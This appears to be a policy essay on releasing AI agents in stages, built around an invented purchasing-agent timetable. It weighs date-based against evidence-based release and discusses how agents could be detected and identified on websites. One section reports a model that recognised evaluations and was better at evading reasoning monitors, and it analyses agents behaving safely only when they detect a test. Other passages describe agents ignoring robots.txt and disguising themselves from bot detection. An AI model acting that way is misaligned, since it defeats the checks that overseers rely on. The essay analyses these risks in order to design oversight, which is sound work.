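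A developer can update an online agent overnight, but the systems agents connect to form a fleet that takes years to replace. If shops replace their checkout software every eight years, and every new version accepts orders from agents, only a quarter of shops will accept them two years after the market opens. NHTSA also legally required manufacturers to reach minimum percentages, whereas a release schedule only sets a maximum. The invented timetable opens every seller to purchasing agents in 2031, but agents might still be able to use only a few of them.

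### Estimates for AI agents

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, estimated how exposed 236 occupations are to AI agents in five American metropolitan areas. They model adoption as a logistic curve with time in calendar years, so k is a rate per year and 4.39/k is a number of years. They also compare their assumed rates with several outside figures.

| What the curve describes | k per year | Time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
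|---|---|---|
| AI-related job postings, United States (fitted) | 0.13 | 34 years |
| Business use of AI of any kind (fitted) | 0.25 | 18 years |
| Agents in New York (assumed) | 0.48 | 9 years |
| Agents in Seattle, Austin and Boston (assumed) | 0.62 | 7 years |
| Agents in the San Francisco Bay Area (assumed) | 0.85 | 5 years |
| Business applications with a built-in agent (from a forecast) | 2.1 | 2 years |

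None of these rates directly measures how fast agents spread. The rate of 0.25 comes from nine annual McKinsey surveys and includes older kinds of machine learning. Gupta and Kumar chose 0.85 for the Bay Area alone because it has the most AI patents and venture capital per person. The top rate comes from the research firm Gartner's prediction that the share of business applications containing an agent would rise from under 5 percent in 2025 to 40 percent by the end of 2026. A company can own such an application without anyone there using the agent.

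Gupta and Kumar's results depend heavily on k. In their main case, 71 percent of the occupations in the Bay Area cross their threshold for moderate exposure by 2027. With k = 0.40 the figure is 2.5 percent, and with k = 1.20 it is 87 percent. The order of the cities stays the same throughout, so the model is more useful for predicting where agents may arrive first than when.

The definition of adoption matters just as much. In McKinsey's mid-2025 survey, 62 percent of organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but only 23 percent were scaling them up. If k is 0.85 and every organisation eventually adopts, the market reached its halfway point in late 2024 by the first measure, and will reach it around the end of 2026 by the second. Gupta and Kumar used the 62 percent to support their timing. For a confinement policy, the number of organisations scaling up seems the better guide,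 because an experiment may involve three people and no real customers.

In a more recent McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues (2026), the share scaling up agents had risen from 27 to 40 percent in a year at large organisations but had not changed at smaller ones.

If all large organisations eventually scale up agents, that rise implies k = 0.59, or about seven and a half years to go from 10 to 90 percent. That is much faster than the 18 years for AI in general and somewhat slower than the assumption for the Bay Area. But this estimate rests on only two surveys. If the true figure for 2026 were 37 percent, going from 10 to 90 percent would take nine and a half years, and if it were 43 percent, just over six. At smaller organisations the implied rate is zero, which may mean that adoption has reached its ceiling or only paused.

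### Why early data can't fix the ceiling or the turning point

The calculation also assumes that every large organisation will eventually scale up agents, but the same two figures fit a lower final share equally well.

| Assumed ceiling | k per year | Half of the ceiling | 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of large organisations | 0.59 | 8 months after the 2026 survey | 4.4 years after it |
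| 60% | 0.89 | 9 months before it | 1.7 years after it |
| 45% | 1.67 | 15 months before it | 1 month after it |

Growth speeds up until adoption reaches half of its ceiling, then slows. A regulator therefore can't tell from the surveys whether growth is still speeding up or nearly over. A third survey would help separate the extreme cases, but early in a product's life even a long series of observations may not be enough. At that stage nearly everyone who will ever adopt has yet to do so, so growth looks much the same whatever the ceiling.

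Suppose the purchasing agent's regional market opens with the 5,000 volunteers from the trial and grows along a logistic curve with k = 0.85 per year. After two years, it would have about 26,000 users if 400,000 people will eventually join, and about 27,000 if 1.2 million will. No regulator could confidently tell these cases apart at that point, yet after six years the market would have about 270,000 users in the first case and 490,000 in the second.

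Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, proved that better statistical methods cannot remove this difficulty. Let N be the eventual number of adopters and m the number seen so far. For any estimate of N that is right on average, the expected squared error, as a fraction of N², is at least of the order of N²/m³. If N is one million, the error is at least roughly as large as N until around 10,000 people have adopted. The bound holds even if the forecaster already knows how strongly people imitate one another and how many adopt on their own at the start.

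When nearly all growth comes from imitation, adoption multiplies at a steady pace in the early years. Going from one adopter to 10,000 then takes about two thirds as long as going from one to a million, even though 10,000 is only 1 percent of a million. Baek and colleagues conclude that in such markets nobody can predict the eventual number of adopters until at least two thirds of the way to the peak in new adoptions. They found the same pattern in data on Amazon products and on COVID-19.

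The limit is much weaker when many people adopt on their own. On the Bass curve with p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, a market of a million reaches its first 10,000 adopters in about ten months, although new adoptions peak after more than seven and a half years. Agents could spread this way if they were advertised or had a well-publicised opening day. But the theorem gives only the smallest possible error when the model is exactly right, and real markets also have recessions, price changes and new competitors.

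Forecasts of home solar adoption show how large the error can be. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), a Bass model was fitted to early sales, and its forecasts of the number of adopters in later quarters were off by 47 percent on average. Sales had not yet begun to follow an S-shaped curve, so the model had little to fit. A model of individual households that look ahead when deciding whether to buy was off by 16 percent. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted a logistic curve repeatedly, each time leaving out more of the most recent months. The estimated ceiling stabilized only when the data extended past the peak in new installations. Its early estimates erred in the opposite direction from those in a previous study, so a forecaster can't rely on always adjusting early estimates upwards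 or always downwards.

Baek and colleagues found that only the size of the market is hard to learn, so an independent estimate of it could make early forecasts much better. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) describes forecasters who borrow parameters from similar products, ask managers for opinions, or start from a prior estimate and revise it as sales come in. For agents, the forecast depends on which similar product is chosen. A regulator would expect the rise to take 18 years if they used business AI in general, but two if they used Gartner's applications.

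The ceiling may also move. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, modelled a group of technologies in which each one's ceiling rises as related technologies develop. Purchasing agents, for example, would appeal to more people as secure payment systems for agents spread and as the agents become more capable. A market that seemed full could then start growing again. In an extended version of the model, too much investment can produce erratic booms and busts. These results are theoretical, and the model treats all technologies as alike, but they are a reason to doubt that adoption of agents will follow one smooth curve.

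Curiosity can also distort the first counts. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) describes the use of agents as the sum of fading novelty and growing usefulness. Some of its data are synthetic, so its estimates are less useful than the idea. Suppose 20 percent of a region's households try a purchasing agent in the first week and most soon lose interest, while regular use climbs slowly towards 60 percent. With plausible rates, total use would fall to about 13 percent after eight months before rising again. Forecasters who fitted a curve to the launch would expect a boom, then might mistake the low point at eight months for failure.

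### What the error does to a fixed timetable

In the invented timetable for the purchasing agent, the regional market opens on 1 January 2029 and every restriction ends two years later. Suppose again that the market starts with 5,000 users, 400,000 eventually join, and each user places four orders a month. The table applies three of the growth rates above to those two years.

| k per year | Users on 1 January 2031 | Maximum spending a month by then | Orders over the two years | Chance of having seen a one-in-a-million fault |
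|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8,200 | €16 million | 0.6 million | 46% |
| 0.85 | 26,000 | €52 million | 1.2 million | 71% |
| 2.1 | 183,000 | €366 million | 5.5 million | More than 99% |

At the slowest rate, the regulator would have a less than even chance of having seen the fault by the time the market opened to everyone. At the fastest rate, the fault would probably appear about five times, but by the end of the stage users could lose more than 20 times as much in a month. The regulator has to choose the two years in January 2027, before it has any adoption data. Making the stage longer to allow for slow growth will delay a useful product unnecessarily if growth is fast, while making it shorter to allow for fast growth may mean the regulator learns almost nothing if growth is slow.

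A cap on the number of users removes much of this uncertainty while it lasts. In the trial with 5,000 volunteers, k makes almost no difference, provided that enough people want to take part. But demand can keep growing while the cap is in place. On a Bass curve with p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, about 6,000 more of the eventual 400,000 users would want an agent after a year if people in the region copied only one another. If they could also see a neighbouring country where a fifth of possible users already had one, about 41,000 more would. The regional market might then open with 11,000 or 46,000 users on the first day, before counting the effect of developers rushing to launch.

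The regulator could measure part of this demand in advance by keeping a waiting list, as Waymo did when it admitted customers gradually in new cities. Joining a waiting list takes little effort, so the list would probably overstate demand. But it would still be more recent than a forecast from 2027, and the regulator could use it to help decide how many people to admit in the first month.

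## Should a boundary widen on a date or on evidence?

When a boundary widens purely on a schedule, nobody has to check first whether the agent is ready, and a waiting list shows only how many people want it. An evidence gate requires that check. Simple statistics give the minimum number of trials needed, which is often more than a small closed market can supply, and developers may have replaced the agent by the time the trials end.

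### What dates and gates each provide

Shops, insurers and others outside the regulator's office can plan around a date. Planning is much harder when the boundary widens only on evidence, because nobody knows when an agent will meet the standard. A shop might finish its new checkout software two years before the first order from an agent arrives.

A date also limits delay by the regulator. An official who lets a harmful agent through may face an inquiry, but one who holds back a useful agent for an extra year rarely will, because the people who would have gained from it don't know what they missed. Once a date is public, the official at least has to explain any delay past it.

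A gate ties release to performance, so it rewards developers for fixing faults early. On a pure schedule, careless and careful developers enter the market on the same date. But somebody has to choose what the gate measures, and developers will then work towards that measure. If the measure is the number of upheld complaints, a developer can improve its record by making the complaint form harder to find.

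### How many clean tasks a gate needs

Suppose a regulator wants to be confident that an agent makes fewer than one serious mistake in 10,000 tasks. Let r be this maximum rate. If the agent's true rate were exactly r and the tasks were independent, the chance of seeing no mistakes in n tasks would be (1 − r)^n. The regulator can choose n so that this chance is at most 5 percent, which means that an agent at the limit would rarely pass by luck:

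(1 − r)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

The short form works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small. A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires 30,000 tasks without a serious mistake. The invented purchasing trial, with 20,000 orders a month, could reach that number in six weeks, but an agent that closes the monthly accounts of 100 companies would need 25 years.

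Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years at 25 mph, day and night. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

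Less serious harms are easier to test for because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough. That is still far more than California's minimum of 50,000 miles in each test phase for light vehicles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before the public used them, and they called for rules designed to change with the technology. Waymo's later record fits this conclusion, since the company reached 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, close to the figure in the report, only by running a public service in several cities. Testing the purchasing agent for rare faults presents the same difficulty. To rule out a fault that affects one order in a million, a regulator needs three million clean orders. The 5,000 volunteers would take 12.5 years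 to place that many, while the regional market would take less than two months.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. The regulator can allow a few failures in a longer test and be just as confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

| Failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance that an agent twice as safe as the limit passes | Chance that one ten times as safe passes |
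|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 77% | More than 99% |

With the shortest test, an agent that makes half as many mistakes as the regulator allows would still fail nearly four times in five. Its developer would reasonably want to try again, but each retry makes an eventual pass weaker evidence that the agent is within the limit. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing a single attempt, but a 64 percent chance of passing at least one of 20. The regulator therefore has to count every attempt, including any the developer made privately.

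Whether a gate uses the observed failure rate or the worst rate still compatible with the results also matters. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes official certificates for AI systems and, for safety-critical uses, requires a system's score to clear the threshold even at the lower end of its confidence interval. The gate in the purchasing agent's timetable was looser. It allowed 120 upheld complaints in 120,000 orders, so an agent whose true rate was exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass about half the time. Saparning's approach would set the limit at about 100 complaints.

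### Why a clean record can mislead

The formula assumes independent tasks. If the 200 enrolled sellers share the 30,000 orders equally, each receives 150. Suppose the agent's mistakes depend entirely on how each seller has written its product page. The trial then contains only 200 independent tests, and a clean record can't rule out that 1.5 percent of sellers, or 300 in a region with 20,000, have pages that would cause mistakes.

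Real orders would probably fall between these extremes. Statisticians correct for clusters by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With 150 orders per seller and a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 orders provide about as much information as 1,900 independent ones, which is enough to rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 630.

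For failures of the whole market, such as a flash crash, the regulator has to count days rather than orders. Six weeks without one show, with 95 percent confidence, only that such failures happen less than about once a fortnight. Showing that they happen less than once a year would take three years without one, with the market at its eventual size.

A clean record also applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. If a developer replaces the model every three months, a six-week test takes up half of each version's life. To save time, a regulator could repeat the old tasks on the new version and then require a shorter trial with customers. The repeated tasks can catch mistakes that the old version had learned to avoid, but they are less useful for finding mistakes in situations nobody has tried.

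Conditions in the trial may also differ from those outside. Volunteers are probably more comfortable with software than their neighbours, and a six-week trial in spring misses the Christmas rush. A harder problem is that each new stage permits things the previous one forbade. The purchasing agent may not take out subscriptions until 2029, so even a perfect record from 2028 can't show how well it handles them. The regulator could have the agent propose subscriptions during the trial without signing them, or let a few hundred volunteers use the next stage's permissions early, with a low spending cap.

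### Models that recognise tests

A clean record is weaker evidence if the agent can tell when it is being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6.2 Astra model showed more signs of knowing that it was under evaluation. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Test results are harder to interpret when a model recognises the test, even though recognition doesn't prove that the model behaves differently because of it.

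A clean test record is weaker evidence if the agent can recognise tests, and the sample-size rule shows how much weaker. Suppose, as a worst case, that an agent never makes a serious mistake when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 percent of 30,000 tasks, only the other 3,000 are informative, and a clean record shows a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If it recognises 99 percent, only 300 are informative, and the limit is 1 in 100. If it recognises all of them, the regulator has learned nothing about its behaviour outside tests. Nobody can measure this share reliably, because evaluators rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down, and a model may notice a test without writing about it.

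The opposite bias is also possible, because an agent that mistakes real systems for part of an exercise may be less careful, as in Anthropic's 2026 incidents. A closed domain could therefore make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use. To find out which, a tester can give the agent the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, such as play money or shops with silly names, and compare its behavior.

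This is a particular problem for confinement, because a closed domain usually looks different from the world outside. The simulated shop in the purchasing agent's timetable is easy to recognise. The trial with real sellers is much harder to distinguish from ordinary shopping because it involves real orders, money and customers, though a €50 cap might reveal that it is a trial. A regulator should therefore give more weight to records from the trial with real sellers. It could also send inspectors who pose as customers or sellers and whose requests look like everyone else's.

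### How far agents change during a stage

Dates have a different weakness, because the agents that arrive on the day may be very unlike those that existed when the regulator chose it. The best-known measure of this change is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent should complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's tasks, largely in software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

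The invented regional market is due to last two years, enough time at this pace for 6.7 doublings, or about a hundredfold increase. If a model could complete 27-hour tasks when the stage opened, its successors could complete 2,700-hour tasks, more than a year of full-time work, by the time it ended. The whole timetable, from January 2027 to January 2031, allows 13 doublings, or a ten-thousandfold increase. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a regulator that writes rules for 2031 now is implicitly assuming that it won't.

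Uncertainty about METR's measurements doesn't change this much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, which would put the two-year increase between 67-fold and 170-fold. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is equivalent to about four months of progress at the current pace.

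A hundredfold increase in the horizon also doesn't mean a hundredfold increase in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but it is no reason to dismiss growth at today's longer horizons.

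A stronger objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models in September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal figure works out to about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

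So METR's horizon is a poor guide to what an agent can do in a particular business, and a regulator should test the purchasing agent on purchases. But a fixed timetable would be a problem even if growth were slower. If horizons in real work doubled only every nine months, they would grow more than sixfold during the regional stage.

The pace may also change within a stage. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it has historically (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI causes most of the acceleration. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months halfway through the regional stage, the stage would span ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase instead of a hundredfold one.

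Evidence gates also get more expensive as agents take on longer tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. If a gate required 30,000 clean results on such tasks, checking them would take 15 reviewers a year, even at an hour each.

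This growth comes from developers changing or replacing their models, although new tools can also make an unchanged model more capable. A timetable that releases "purchasing agents" as a category is dangerous because it can admit a model built after the rules were written on the strength of its predecessor's record. A stage short enough to limit growth to two doublings would last only seven months, less time than many shops need to prepare. The regulator could avoid this problem by applying the published dates to the market and its rules, and certifying each version of an agent separately.

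### What deadlines did to drug reviews

American drug regulation provides the best evidence on what happens when officials have to judge safety by a deadline. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. Reviews became much faster, although the extra staff must have helped.

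Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that FDA approvals bunched in the weeks just before review deadlines. They compared drugs the agency approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times.

| Later event | Odds ratio for approvals just before the deadline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
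| New "black box" warning, the most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If companies or the FDA withdrew 2 percent of the other drugs, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that they withdrew about 10 percent of those approved just before a deadline. The confidence interval is very wide because withdrawals are rare. At its lower end, the withdrawal rate for drugs approved just before a deadline would be 2.6 percent, close to the 2 percent assumed for the others.

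FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that correcting them left the link statistically insignificant. Carpenter defended the finding. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may have cut short the final discussions of a drug and of how to communicate its risks. Deadlines may not explain the whole link, since a drug with a doubtful safety record probably takes longer to review and so reaches the deadline more often.

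Others argue that the speed was worth the harm. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to new drugs under the fee system saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs companies later withdrew led to the loss of no more than about 56,000. Both findings can be true, because deadlines can make some decisions worse and still save lives overall.

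The FDA could still refuse a drug at its deadline, whereas an automatic release date would not let the regulator refuse an agent. A common date would also make the bunching worse. If 40 developers want to enter the regional market on 1 January 2029, the regulator will receive most of their test records in the preceding autumn. It could spread the work by giving each developer a separate decision deadline, counted from the day the developer submits a complete record.

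### Earliest dates with gates

If the published date is only the earliest possible opening, shops know when they have to be ready, though they can't be sure that any agents will have qualified by then. The regulator also needs a deadline for deciding, perhaps 60 days after a developer submits its record, and should refuse in writing if the evidence falls short. If the regulator misses the deadline, the agent stays in its current domain and the developer can go to court.

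An earliest date has a cost when an agent is ready sooner. If an agent would save 400,000 users €10 a month each, and it passed its gate six months early, waiting for the date would cost those users €24 million. The delay may be worth that much if shops need the six months to get ready. If every enrolled seller is ready, the regulator gains little by waiting, so it could be given the power to open the market early with, say, three months' notice.

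The regulator also has to decide whether one agent's failure should delay the others. If each agent has its own gate, a careless developer delays only itself. But testing agents one at a time can't reveal a crash that many agents cause together, so the market as a whole also needs a gate, such as three months at the current size without a circuit breaker tripping. Developers that have passed their own gates would have to wait until the market passes too, even if they had done nothing wrong.

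### Automatic narrowing after incidents

A rule can also narrow a boundary. For example, the regulator could announce that a purchasing agent's monthly spending cap will drop from €2,000 to €200 whenever upheld complaints reach a certain number. The developer would know the penalty in advance, and officials would not have to argue about it while losses mounted.

The trigger has to allow for chance. If a new version goes to 1 percent of regional users and performs normally, the regulator expects about 16 upheld complaints a month. With a trigger of 24, the regulator would detect a doubling of the complaint rate within a month more than nine times in ten. But a sound agent would also reach 24 by chance in about one month in 27, so it would have roughly a one in three chance of losing its higher cap at least once a year. Raising the trigger to 28 would reduce that chance to about 5 percent a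 year, but would miss a doubling in about one month in five. The regulator could investigate at 24 complaints and cut the cap at 28.

Automatic penalties also give developers a reason to hide incidents. And a rule that restricts every agent at once during a shortage could make the shortage worse by stopping thousands of households' orders on the same day.

### Authority that lapses or follows the evidence

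A licence with an expiry date reverses the default of a release schedule, because the agent's permission ends unless someone renews it. Saparning's certificates would have expiry dates, and the issuing authority could suspend or revoke them earlier after a serious incident or a change in the model's behaviour.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) gives the most detailed scheme for widening an agent's permissions on evidence. Permissions rise through tiers, from small pre-approved tasks to signing contracts, creating other agents and finally modifying itself, with a higher budget at each tier. An agent's tier depends on three tests, which measure whether it keeps to its limits when its instructions are shortened, whether it rejects invented facts, and whether it changes its position when there are good reasons to. The lowest result sets the tier, so an agent can't make up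 for breaking its limits by being good at rejecting invented facts.

The scores then decay with time. An agent that scored R has an effective score of R × e^(−λt) after t years, where λ is the rate of decay. With a score of 0.9, a threshold of 0.7 and a decay rate of 0.5 a year, an agent would lose its tier after six months unless it passed a new audit. Random audits can demote it sooner, and any change to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, cancels its certificate. An agent can pass work only to agents that hold the required tier.

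Baxi offers proofs that the scheme limits losses, rewards robustness and stays safe as it grows, but they show less than they seem to. The limit on losses follows directly from each tier's budget and covers only contract penalties, which may be much smaller than the harm to other people. The proof about rewards assumes that a more capable agent earns no more than a weaker one in the same tier, which is unlikely in a real market.

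The proof that safety never falls as the economy grows appears to be wrong. Baxi measures safety as the average robustness of all agents, weighted by the money each puts at risk. If one agent scores 0.9 and a newcomer with the same amount at risk scores 0.7, the average falls to 0.8, even though the newcomer passed its audit.

The case for testing robustness separately from ability is also weaker than it looks. Baxi's earlier work found almost no correlation between a model's size and its resistance to invented facts, but tested only nine models. With so few, the measured correlation of 0.083 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Baxi acknowledges that the scheme still needs a simulation or a pilot, that nobody has calibrated the thresholds, and that full audits are expensive.

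Cancelling a certificate after any change to the model would prevent a developer from passing the tests with one model and selling another, but it would also punish a developer for fixing a security flaw. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a more selective system that records what each permission depends on. When something changes, the system re-examines only the evidence that the change affects, then reduces or restores the agent's authority, up to a ceiling set by whoever the agent works for.

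This works even if the agent hasn't changed. Shajari's example is a trading agent tested in normal markets. After a severe disruption, the test results are still accurate but no longer apply to current conditions, so the agent might need human approval for trades or be limited to making recommendations. Each change in authority gets a new number. If an agent receives permission for an order under number 41, and change number 42 reduces its authority while the order is in a queue, the system rejects the order and the agent has to ask again. For the purchasing agent, the same method could block queued orders to a seller as soon as someone discovered that criminals had taken over the seller's website.

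It is hard to know which permissions a change affects. A list of approved sellers is clearly tied to particular permissions, but retraining a language model may affect nearly everything it does, so most of the evidence would need re-examining anyway. Shajari tested the design only in prepared scenarios with a simulated stockbroker, where the software could cut authority, restore it and reject outdated orders. Shajari does not claim that the design is guaranteed to prevent harm or that it would work in other fields. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes a related design for large companies, in which every autonomous action needs explicit authorisation, but reports no empirical results.

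Expiry also becomes harder to enforce as people come to rely on an agent. If 400,000 households order through it, a regulator would hesitate to let its licence lapse merely because an auditor was late, just as Congress hesitated to stop the trains in 2015. When the licence expired, the agent could instead return to its previous stage, with a €50 limit on each order, so households could still buy screws while the audit continued.

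A simulated market could test much of this cheaply. With the published code for *Magentic Marketplace*, researchers could give some agents permanent permissions and others permissions that decay, then replace the models, add dishonest sellers and compare the losses. They could also find out how often sound agents lose their permissions by mistake, which nobody has yet measured for any of these designs.

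## Who would have to comply, and could anyone check?

Letting an agent's permission shrink or expire has no effect unless someone refuses the requests it no longer covers. That could be the company that trained the model, the company that rents out the computers, or the shop that receives the agent's order, but each sees only part of what the agent does.

### Where a rule could apply

| Party | What it controls | How an agent could get round it |
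|---|---|---|
| Model developers | The model and access to it | Use a model that anyone can download |
| Cloud providers | The computers that agents run on | Run on a private or foreign machine |
| Firms that deploy agents | Tools, passwords and instructions | The firm itself may want looser limits |
| Websites | Their own pages, accounts and checkouts | Pose as a person |
| Payment networks and banks | Spending across all shops | Use the customer's ordinary card, or cryptocurrency |
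| Individual users | The task and the accounts they hand over | The user may not know or care about the limits |

Of the groups that might have to comply, model developers are the smallest. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A regulator could therefore reach most popular agents through OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But it would need much more information than the agents' makers publish. The index found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and it found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents.

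A model developer also can't see everything that matters. In the invented purchasing trial, each volunteer's agent may spend €50 an order and €200 a month. If each of the 200 enrolled sellers checked only its own orders, an agent could place one €50 order with every seller and spend €10,000 without any of them noticing. The customer's bank would see the total and could decline the fifth order. But the bank couldn't stop an agent from deleting emails, because no money moves, so the mail provider would have to enforce any limit on deletions.

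Several parties may have to cooperate on a single check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda separate from the Singapore government's own guidance, divides the work of identifying agents. Model developers would report significant changes to a model, agent developers would build the system that issues credentials, and the firms using the agents would renew those credentials after a change. Cloud platforms would tie each credential to an approved computing environment, so that a thief couldn't use it elsewhere. If the model developer doesn't report a change, the other parties won't know that the credential needs renewing.

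The chance of getting caught also determines how large a fine must be. In the earlier ten-firm game, each firm gained €4 million by releasing its agents early. To remove that gain on average, the fine has to exceed €20 million if the regulator catches one offender in five, and €80 million if it catches one in 20. A small developer could not pay the larger fine.

### Telling an agent from a person

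The simplest way for a website to keep agents out is to publish a robots.txt file, which asks automated visitors to leave certain pages alone, but programs can ignore it. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* found that 13.26 percent of AI bots' requests bypassed these files in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3 percent in late 2024. In TollBit's European data for the first half of 2026, about 15 percent of the AI programs that fetch pages for users reached forbidden addresses, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*.

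*The Agentic Web Index* from Known Agents is much more reassuring, reporting that bots follow the rules 98.5 percent of the time across more than 5,000 sites. The two companies, which both sell tools for managing bots, measure different things. Known Agents includes search engines and other bots that have little to do with AI, and AI assistants make only 3.8 percent of the bot visits it counts. If those assistants ignored the rules 15 percent of the time and every other bot always obeyed, overall compliance would still be 99.4 percent.

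Part of the disagreement is about what the rules cover. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply when a user asks ChatGPT to fetch a page, and Perplexity, an AI search company, generally ignores the file in that situation. Anthropic says its bots respect it, while TollBit counts any visit to a forbidden page as a bypass. An exemption for user requests would cover every purchasing agent, since they all act for a user.

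Few websites block bots that ignore requests to stay out. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reported a test of 21,491 sites by DataDome, which sells protection against bots. About 65 percent of the sites let all ten test bots through. Many of those sites may have had no reason to block them, but a regulator couldn't count on the sites to enforce a boundary without new equipment.

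Estimates of how much traffic is automated also vary. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, put bots at 57.5 percent of page requests in June 2026, while Known Agents put them at 35 percent of visits. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* that no single company sees the whole web and no standard measure exists. Most of these bots only collect pages, but the security company HUMAN found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by 7,851 percent in a year, though from an unstated base.

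Such agents are hard to spot because they often use an ordinary browser on a home internet connection, but they behave differently from people. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where seven agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Some agents pasted whole passages instead of typing, or jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. The researchers' software used such differences to detect all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one.

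Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, combined behaviour with the timing and technical details of each connection. Their software told six agents, human visitors and older crawlers apart with 100 percent accuracy. It was much less reliable when it had only three requests to go on, which matters if a shop wants to stop an agent before it orders. Both experiments used the researchers' own websites, and Wang and colleagues accept that future agents may act more like people. A developer that wanted to avoid detection could fairly easily add typing delays and mouse movements.

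False alarms would be a bigger problem for shops. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly obstructed 7 to 15 percent of real traffic. Suppose a shop has 10,000 visitors a day, 2 percent of them agents, and its detector stops 99 percent of the agents but also 7 percent of the people. The detector would stop 198 agents and 686 people a day, so most shops would switch it off.

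### Tying an agent to its owner and its stage

Agents could instead carry identification. *How to Count AIs*, a law article, separates "thin" identification, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which distinguishes one agent from another over time. Thin identification is enough to collect a fine. A release schedule also needs some thick identification, because the regulator admits a particular version of an agent to a stage, and software can copy itself, split or merge.

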